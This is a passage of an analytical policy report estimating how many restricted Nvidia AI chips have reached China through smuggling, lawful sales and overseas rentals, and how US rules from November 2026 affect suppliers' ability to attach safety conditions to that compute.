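Epoch AI assumes that 50–100% of the Supermicro servers and 0–100% of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Taking the middle of each range reduces the 282,000 H100e to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is four times that.

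| Share of smuggling that comes to light | If every allegation is true | After the adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million H100e | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 350,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e |

The last column is close to the result of Epoch AI's full model, which repeatedly draws each uncertain number at random. For this route, the model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

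The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI bases its central value of 25% partly on tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where 33% is. It gives a range of 10% to 80%, although one of its notes puts the top at 60%. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a smuggler once can expose years of earlier shipments.

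Applying one detection rate to every case is also questionable, because two huge cases make up most of the list. A scheme involving tens of thousands of chips is presumably harder to hide than one involving a few hundred. If most of the undetected schemes are small, investigators have found a larger share of the chips than of the schemes, and the total number of smuggled chips is lower than a 25% rate implies.

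### The market inside China

In the second route, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Its 90% range is 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, and it assumes that a vendor typically sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. These ranges draw on news reports. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips.

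Epoch AI allows for much larger vendors between April and July 2025, when the US had blocked sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months, with a single seller handling about $400 million. Epoch AI then scales up the result, because it thinks about 18% of smuggled chips reach their users without passing through such vendors. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

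To combine the routes, Epoch AI averages random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion cases because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, nearer 700,000 than 530,000 despite this weighting, because both distributions have a long upper tail and averaging the draws raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the range, putting the combined low end of 290,000 above the low end of either route alone. That would be justified if the two routes' errors were unrelated, but both draw on some of the same cases and newspaper investigations. The chips that the Financial Times traced to Chinese sellers may include some of the Supermicro servers. The published range is therefore probably too narrow. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, which is a stronger claim than its diversion route supports.

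### How the estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk extended it through 2025. Epoch AI sets the figures side by side, with 90% ranges:

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
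| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Through 2025 | ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Through 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 has 30% more chips than ChinaTalk's but 54% more computing power, because Epoch AI thinks about half the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. The Financial Times had described one of these, the B200, as the most sought-after chip on the market.

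The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its method of multiplying the number of vendors by sales per vendor, and most of its ranges, from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Of the three, only Epoch AI's includes a separate check, its list of diversion cases. Still, every central estimate is far too large to fit Belfield's 2024 description of smuggling as small in scale.

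Trade statistics provide different evidence. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian and American officials than from Chinese customs, because China does not outlaw the sale of these chips.

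At the prices in the Supermicro and Financial Times cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy very roughly 140,000 to 180,000 H100e, a large quantity for one route. But trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third country and the two customs services classify the journey differently. Epoch AI describes the gap only as consistent with smuggling. Some of these servers may already be in Epoch AI's list of cases, so the figure supports the main estimate but should not be added to it.

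Researchers who count only documented shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. C4ADS thinks its findings are almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips that the available records mention explicitly.

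### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people, including Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, supposedly for its own use. It also alleges that the defendants used false documents and deceived inspectors to hide where the servers were going. Prosecutors give a specific amount for only one period, alleging that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the $2.5 billion did, because prosecutors also wrote that most of the company's orders ended up there.

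These are accusations. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, as Fortune (2026) reported in May, and prosecutors had not named Supermicro as a defendant.

The figure for Megaspeed was based on weaker evidence when Epoch AI used it. Press reports said the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, since 2023, and that Nvidia's checks had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 is the difference between those two numbers. The missing chips could be in a warehouse or a third country, so Epoch AI's range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

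On 8 December 2026, prosecutors linked the two cases by charging Shuwei Shao, a Chinese national, with conspiring with Liaw and another original defendant to send servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. This appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially tied Megaspeed to smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

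The new charges make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, which would raise Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI had treated the cases as separate, with different companies and suppliers. If the same servers are in both, it has counted some of them twice, and the estimate should be lower. In the simple calculation above, with 25% detection, removing Megaspeed's chips would lower the total from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e, while counting all of them would raise it to about 790,000.

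*Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that The New York Times matched serial numbers in Chinese loan filings to nearly 400 servers with restricted chips. The servers were at companies with ties to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, or her family. Most held H100 or H200 chips, and 28 held Blackwells. At the usual eight chips per server, the servers would hold about 3,200 chips in total. Even if all of these chips came through Megaspeed, which the filings do not establish, they would account for about 6% of the 50,000.

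Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang had known since 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia's staff look at some of the chips.

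The testimony makes it hard to argue that smuggling is negligible, but it does little to establish how many chips are smuggled. In an interview with House committees two days earlier, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the Republican summary quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

Very little of the total has been proven in court. A Houston company and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 chips to that case, less than 1% of the H100-equivalents on its list.

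### Can smuggled chips support a large training run?

Much of the early reporting described a trade too scattered to supply the thousands of closely connected chips that a large training run needs. Many sellers had a few dozen chips a month, and one vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. A developer could build a cluster from orders of this size, but it would take months. The cluster might also mix chips of different generations, in which case the slower chips would hold back the rest.

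The larger cases are better suited to training. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nine-tenths of the alleged smuggled computing power, and the Supermicro case involves complete servers, in which the chips are already connected in groups. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say US authorities suspect Alibaba was one of several end customers for the Supermicro servers. If one company received a fifth of those servers, it would have about 28,000 H100e.

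Nvidia refuses to service smuggled clusters, which makes them harder to run. Chips fail regularly in a large training run, and one failure can stop the others until engineers replace the part. A developer can keep spare servers and train its own repair staff, so the lack of service probably only lowers utilisation and raises costs.

Reports linking particular developers to smuggled chips are suggestive at best. According to Fortune (2025), in early 2025 US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that DeepSeek had evaded export controls to build its R1 model, and US officials were investigating whether it had obtained chips through third parties in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was among the Chinese firms that tried training on domestic chips but had to return to Nvidia's, and that another Chinese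 developer, Moonshot, trained its Kimi K3 model on "potentially smuggled" Blackwell chips.

Moonshot may have used smuggled Blackwells, but it could also have rented them abroad, where a cloud company could have cut it off during training. If the chips were smuggled, Moonshot has already used them to train one of China's most prominent models.

### Will the flow continue?

Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e. Part of the increase came from the H20 ban, which sent Chinese buyers to the black market. Nvidia can now get licences to sell the H200 in China, which gives buyers less reason to smuggle chips of that generation, although Blackwells remain off limits. But the November 2026 rule on remote access may lead developers who can no longer rent Blackwells abroad to try to buy smuggled ones.

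Smuggling remains profitable. Epoch AI reports that chips on the Chinese black market can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one broker on its list resold about $50 million of hardware for more than $103 million. If demand stayed flat, a rising premium would be an early sign that enforcement was working. But these prices come from deals in 2024 and 2025, before the Supermicro arrests, so they cannot show whether chips became scarcer in late 2026.

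Enforcement has tightened. Prosecutors have broken up several networks, and in one failed scheme the buyers did not pass Nvidia's customer checks, according to the company's statement in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Seizures are still small. The Houston investigation recovered more than $50 million in hardware and cash, about 2% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Malaysia now requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, under a measure dated 31 December 2025 in the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). The $3.2 billion gap in the trade data predates this measure.

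On 30 November 2026, Nvidia also announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies each product's identity and location for audits by the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Such checks could expose a large diversion much sooner. Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed for months after US investigators became suspicious, and it might have learned from location reports within weeks that chips were missing.

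The requirement is company policy and covers one class of customer. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, proposed a broader legal requirement to build location verification into export-controlled chips. Either measure would mostly affect future sales. A location check also only reveals that a chip has moved, and does not let the supplier switch the chip off.

If smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026. At half that rate, it would reach about 900,000. Even if smuggling stopped, the chips already in China would keep working for years.

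## How much can suppliers still control the chips they sell or rent to Chinese developers?

Suppliers can set terms for the chips they rent to Chinese developers and enforce those terms every day, but they lose nearly all control of a chip once they sell and deliver it. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e in data centres abroad and had lawfully bought about 460,000 H100e of foreign chips for use in China.

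Suppliers could therefore have required safeguards from Chinese developers mainly through chip rentals. Since November 2026, the US government and companies that sell Nvidia's chips have moved to stop most large rentals rather than require safeguards for them.

### Control before and after delivery

A data centre operator keeps possession of the chips it rents out, so it can suspend a developer's account at any point in a months-long training run or ask for new evidence of safeguards whenever the developer wants more chips.

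The operator has less control over the model than over the chips. Developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, throughout a run. A developer cut off two months into a three-month run can resume from its last checkpoint elsewhere, if it has access to enough chips. Developers also usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so an audit before the run can examine only their plans and past conduct. Once the developer has downloaded the finished weights, the operator can penalize it only by refusing to rent to it again.

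After a sale, the supplier can still withhold four things:

| What the supplier can withhold | Effect on the owner | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Future orders | Falls behind as newer chips come out | Strong, if the owner expects to buy more |
| Servicing | Has to find and fix faults without the maker's engineers | Moderate for a large cluster, weak for a small one |
| Spare parts | Loses capacity as chips and network parts fail | Weak at first, stronger with age |
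| Software updates | Keeps the installed version but misses fixes and improvements | Weak |

Suppliers get the most leverage from future orders, because a developer that wants to stay at the frontier will soon need faster chips. But a supplier can only threaten to cut off customers it still sells to. The US has barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China since 2022, so most buyers there would lose little if sales stopped.

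Withholding repairs and parts reduces a cluster's capacity slowly. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and the owner could not replace any, 73% would still work after three years, and the owner could have trained several models by then.

### Lawful sales to China

ChinaTalk counted the AI chips that foreign companies had lawfully sold in China since 2020:

| Chip | When Nvidia could sell it freely | Chips | H100e |
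|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Two AMD models | Not applicable | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The total is about 462,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. ChinaTalk trusts this estimate more than its others because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The A100 figure is the weakest because Nvidia sold that model worldwide, so ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share. Nvidia made the later models only for China.

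H20s make up almost half of the total but are better suited to running models than to training them. The H800s are the most useful for training. The count includes chips that have since worn out, and the oldest A100s could now be six years old.

The United States reopened part of this market in January 2026 with a rule covering chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The chips' total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 and H200 both score about 15,800, while Blackwell chips score far above the limit.

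Some of the rule's conditions protect American buyers. An exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay US orders, and the rule limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory also has to test every shipment.

Other conditions apply to the Chinese buyer after delivery. The buyer must screen its customers and keep prohibited users, such as military bodies, from reaching the chips remotely. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must name the intended remote users in countries of concern. The application must also describe the buyer's physical security and include a commitment that the receiving facility will limit customers' access for training and running models.

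A licence could require safeguards against misuse in the same way. They would be hard to enforce after delivery, when the chips are in a Chinese company's building and the main penalty for a breach is losing the next licence. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, describes procurement records showing that a Chinese university on a US export blacklist, with deep ties to the military, bought H200s in October 2026. The chips may have been smuggled, in which case the licence terms never applied to them, but a prohibited user still obtained them.

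ChinaTalk left H200s out of its total because Chinese orders were still unconfirmed in April and, it said, in "regulatory limbo". Each H200 delivered since then adds one H100e, so about 460,000 of them would double the lawful total. Beijing's curbs on buying Nvidia chips could keep purchases well below what Washington allows.

### Renting from data centres abroad

Chinese companies could get newer chips by renting them. ChinaTalk's median estimate of the compute they could reach abroad is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than a third of its estimate of the total compute they could use, 2.8 million H100e.

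ChinaTalk produced the estimate by first listing known projects and giving each a range of possible sizes. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses through Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk had confirmed chip counts for a few sites, such as those used by INF Tech. It estimated capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres from tender documents and press reports, then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. A simulation repeatedly drew values from all these ranges.

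ChinaTalk calls Chinese firms' use of rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties". Imports show up in company accounts, but cloud companies do not have to publish who rents their chips. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. Little is known about neoclouds, the smaller clouds that specialise in AI chips, although ChinaTalk had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking them for access.

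A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's compute from what its developers would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. This supports the total but not the amount rented, because if rentals were actually 600,000, more smuggled or Chinese-made chips could make up the difference.

The estimate also combines two kinds of access. Some of the chips belong to foreign cloud companies, which can suspend a Chinese customer. Others are in clusters that Chinese companies built abroad. If a Chinese subsidiary owns the chips, a US-aligned supplier has little more control over them than over chips it delivered to China, although the host country's government could still intervene. Suppliers could therefore probably impose conditions on less than 1.03 million H100e.

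The delay in sending data between China and the data centres seems unlikely to prevent Chinese developers from using this compute for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason for doubt. In training, the chips must exchange results very quickly, but they do so inside the data centre. The developer can send its data in advance and wait a fraction of a second for a response to its commands. A better reason for doubt is that the chips are spread across many sites and companies, so no single developer could use them all for one run.

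### What US rules allowed before November 2026

Renting was lawful because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long held that cloud computing was not an export. BIS issued an opinion saying so in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. In January 2025, it moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule. When it later declined to enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

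BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

Under the guidance, "bona fide operators" of existing data centres did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) points out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when further notice might come. The wording suggests that BIS thought it could order companies to stop servicing these chips, which would make servicing depend more on the government and less on the supplier's commercial choice. But a Chinese subsidiary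 could keep running the chips it had already installed, and the guidance did not restrict renting from companies without a Chinese parent.

The US government began to look more closely at rentals after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American ones. In August, BIS's enforcement staff started compiling two lists of countries, one of those through which smugglers moved chips into China and one of those where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual because remote use was still legal, and it was unclear whether BIS had any power to stop it.

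### The hardware behind Kimi K3

Moonshot seems to have trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips, but the public evidence doesn't show how it got access to them. Shortly after K3's release, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department. Stanciuc treats K3 as proof that Chinese developers could get access to Blackwell chips legally. Tom's Hardware described the chips as "potentially smuggled" Blackwells.

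These accounts could all be partly true. Someone might have exported chips to Thailand in breach of US rules and then rented them to Moonshot, or Moonshot might have used some chips in China and others abroad.

Whether a supplier could have imposed conditions on the run depends on where the chips were. If Moonshot rented them in Thailand, the operator could have required safeguards before the run and suspended the account during it. If the chips were in China, no US-aligned supplier could have done either. An operator that had obtained its chips illegally could still cut off its customer, but it would be unlikely to help the US government enforce anything.

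### The restrictions of November 2026

Nvidia acted a week before the government. On 9 November, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had required its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their chips for non-Chinese customers. It would no longer sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. The quota limited the share of chips, not their number, so a cloud company with 100,000 chips could still have rented 49,000 to one Chinese developer.

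Chinese companies expected their access to chips to get worse. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne on 12 November, three people familiar with the matter described a rush to reserve capacity abroad. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in Nvidia chips overseas, and smaller developers were considering approaching data centres in Southeast Asia. Traders had also begun to stockpile restricted chips inside China.

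The companies were worried about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the Commerce Department authority over remote use of restricted technology. The House had passed it 369 to 22 in January, but the Senate had not yet acted on it. The companies feared that a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive would build support for the bill.

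Without waiting for the Senate, BIS (2026) announced a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written, which took effect on 19 November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips and still does not treat every cloud rental as an export. Anyone who exports the chips or transfers them abroad needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.

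Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s based on that chip's TPP. It applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share work, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a networked cluster among buildings. The threshold is far below the 10,000 or more chips that Barnett thinks training a frontier model may need.

The rule also applies to chips already in data centres. An operator that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot switch off chips in Malaysia, so it threatens to restrict the operator's future purchases. Suppliers have the same leverage after any sale, but it works better on a cloud company that depends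 on buying each new generation of Nvidia chips.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show to users. Many of the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption would need some way to check what its customer is running. An operator enforcing safeguards would need a similar ability.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. According to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports. These reports could give the government some of the information ChinaTalk was unable to get.

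Within a week of the rule taking effect, some sellers went further than it required and told neoclouds they would not supply chips to buyers that planned to rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports this, citing a CNBC report with two unnamed sources. Owners put thousands of Nvidia B300s up for sale, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month.

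*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes further disruption in Southeast Asia, citing reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four countries there named in the rule, and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. It also says that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The US government would have more power over the chips there than over any others a Chinese developer could use.

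### Safeguards or refusal

Suppliers that refuse to rent chips to Chinese developers give up their best chance to require safeguards. Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 50,000 chips in Malaysia for three months. As conditions of the rental, the operator could ask for a safety plan before the run and test the model at agreed checkpoints. It could also make the next rental depend on how the developer released the model. If the operator refuses and the developer trains on smuggled or Chinese-made chips instead, no supplier can ask for any of this.

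The rush to reserve capacity suggests that the threat of losing access would have mattered to Chinese developers. By ChinaTalk's figures, ending all rentals would cut the compute available to Chinese companies from 2.8 million to about 1.8 million H100e. US-aligned suppliers would have almost no control over the remaining compute.

The case for refusal begins with a different danger, which is that advanced models could help China's armed forces and intelligence services. BIS wants to prevent this, and its stated concerns include weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Safeguards can stop a member of the public from getting help with a pathogen, but a government that has the weights can remove the safeguards. Someone mainly worried about the Chinese state would therefore still consider it a mistake to rent chips to a developer that follows good safety practices.

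Refusing access is also easier to enforce than requiring safeguards. An operator can check where a customer's parent company is based more easily than whether the customer's model will resist misuse, and it earns money by being lenient about safeguards. Cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much they rented to Chinese firms, which is a reason to doubt a scheme that relies on them to inspect training runs. A developer could also comply until it had the finished weights and then publish them without safeguards.

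These arguments are strongest if refusal leaves Chinese developers with too little compute to train a frontier model, because then there would be no Chinese frontier model without safeguards, at least for a time. If the remaining 1.8 million H100e are enough, refusal would slow Chinese developers down but leave suppliers with no say over the safeguards on those developers' models.

Under the November rule, BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could approve a large rental on the condition that the developer submits to safety tests and protects the weights, and refuse developers with military ties. The sellers' stricter policy makes such conditional approvals less likely, because a neocloud has little reason to seek permission to serve a Chinese developer if serving one would mean losing its supply of chips.

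## What share of the world's AI computing power is beyond suppliers' control, now and by 2030?

About 9% of the world's AI compute was beyond suppliers' control at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.8 million H100e out of 20 million. This unconditioned pool has probably grown to about 3.3 million H100e since then, but its share has fallen to about 6%, because the rest of the world is adding chips much faster than China. By 2030 the pool could be 8 to 25 times as large as in 2025 and still make up only 2% to 7% of the world total.

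### Adding up the parts

In April 2026, ChinaTalk counted the compute that Chinese developers could use, wherever it was.

| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 4.5% |
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 462,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 2.3% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 2.3% |
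| Unconditioned compute | 1.8 million | 1.1 to 3.0 million | 9% |
| Chips used in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 5% |
| Everything Chinese developers can use | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 14% |

The last column uses a world stock of 20 million H100e, the compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 16 million of that was running, since a new chip can take months to install. ChinaTalk also counts chips sold, so its figure is comparable to the 20 million.

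The counts for China and the world don't match perfectly. The world total covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei but leaves out the smaller Chinese makers, which would add about 1%. Neither count deducts worn-out chips. This probably overstates China's share slightly, because its lawful purchases include chips from 2020, while most of the world's stock is less than two years old.

ChinaTalk's overall range of 1.8 to 4.8 million is almost exactly the sum of the four low ends and the sum of the four high ends. The same method gives 1.1 to 3.0 million for unconditioned compute. But all the estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either extreme. If their errors are unrelated, some of them cancel out, and the margins combine like this:

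combined margin = √(margin₁² + margin₂² + margin₃²)

Unconditioned compute then totals 1.4 to 2.7 million H100e, or 7% to 14% of the world stock. Most of the uncertainty at the upper end comes from smuggling. Replacing ChinaTalk's figure for smuggled chips with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e gives a total of about 2.0 million, or 10% of the world stock.

### Checks against other estimates

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, compared with 9% in ChinaTalk's count. Most of the gap exists because Epoch AI counted only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers had bought openly. In ChinaTalk's count, those chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world stock. Chips from smaller Chinese makers add another 1%, and smuggled chips add 2.3%.

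This agreement is limited evidence that the totals are right, because ChinaTalk took its Nvidia and Huawei figures from Epoch AI. If Epoch AI miscounted Huawei's Ascend chips, both totals are wrong.

Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises an October 2026 analysis of trade records and domestic production, which found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including domestically produced chips. Chinese trade records probably include some of the smuggled servers.

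ChinaTalk's own cross-check is much weaker. Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI services need, without using chip sales. He calculated that chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation systems and surveillance need 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Deployed chips are idle for part of the day, so he divided by 55% to get 431,000. He then added 128,000 for training, for a minimum of about 558,000.

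Corvino then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any given moment, and divided 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million. That almost exactly matches the count of chips, but it depends heavily on the 20% assumption, which he based on conversations and the range others had proposed. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million.

The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for users or for the next training run. If 20% is the share of chips actually working, Corvino should have divided only the number of busy chips by it. That number is about 271,000 H100e (the 237,000 plus 34,000 for training, averaged over a full year), which would bring the total to 1.4 million. Demand is therefore compatible with the supply count, but it would also be compatible with half or twice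 as much compute.

The Chinese government has published a figure as well. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025, or 1,590 billion billion operations per second. The reader did not give the number format, and the conversion depends on it:

| If the figure refers to | Operations per second on one H100 | China's total |
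|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 trillion | 0.8 million H100e |
| 16-bit numbers | 989 trillion | 1.6 million H100e |
| 32-bit numbers | 67 trillion | 24 million H100e |

The speech's figure most plausibly refers to 16-bit computing, since a 32-bit figure would mean China had more compute than the whole world, and an 8-bit figure would mean it had less than Chinese makers alone had sold. This is an inference from the size of the number, and the speech is not known to have specified the precision.

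On that reading, the official total is close to the 1.8 million H100e of unconditioned compute. It should be a little lower if it covers only working data centres. If a fifth of China's chips were still waiting to be installed, the same share Epoch AI estimates for the world, about 1.5 million H100e would have been running. It is unclear whether officials know about the smuggled chips or include them in the total.

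*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies use between 670,000 and 9 million H100e abroad, probably near the low end if press reports are accurate. If the figure is 670,000, Chinese developers could use about 2.5 million H100e in total. The compute abroad would not change the amount of unconditioned compute, because suppliers can still cut off most of those chips.

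### How a forecast for 2026 turned out

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire chips equivalent to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. One B300 does roughly as much 8-bit arithmetic as 2.5 H100s, so this equals about 800,000 H100e. Grunewald expected legally bought H200s to provide 60% of the total and Chinese-made Ascends 25%. The other 15% would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.

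The forecast was much too low for Huawei. It implied 200,000 H100e of Chinese-made Ascends, or at most 320,000 if the last category was all Ascends. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is 880,000, more than Grunewald expected from all sources combined. He thought a shortage of HBM would limit production, but Huawei found ways around it.

Nvidia had licences to export H200s to China, but Epoch AI notes that it had not begun shipping them by the end of January. Grunewald's forecast implied 480,000 H200s over the year. There is no public count of how many China has received.

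Even without any H200s, China will probably acquire more computing power than Grunewald expected. Chinese makers will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026 if Huawei's rivals keep their market share. Smuggling would add 240,000 to 480,000 if it continued at 50–100% of its 2025 rate. The total would be 1.3 to 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.5 million at the top of Grunewald's range. Most of it would come from Chinese-made chips, which US licence terms can't cover, rather than the licensed H200s he expected.

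### The pool through 2030

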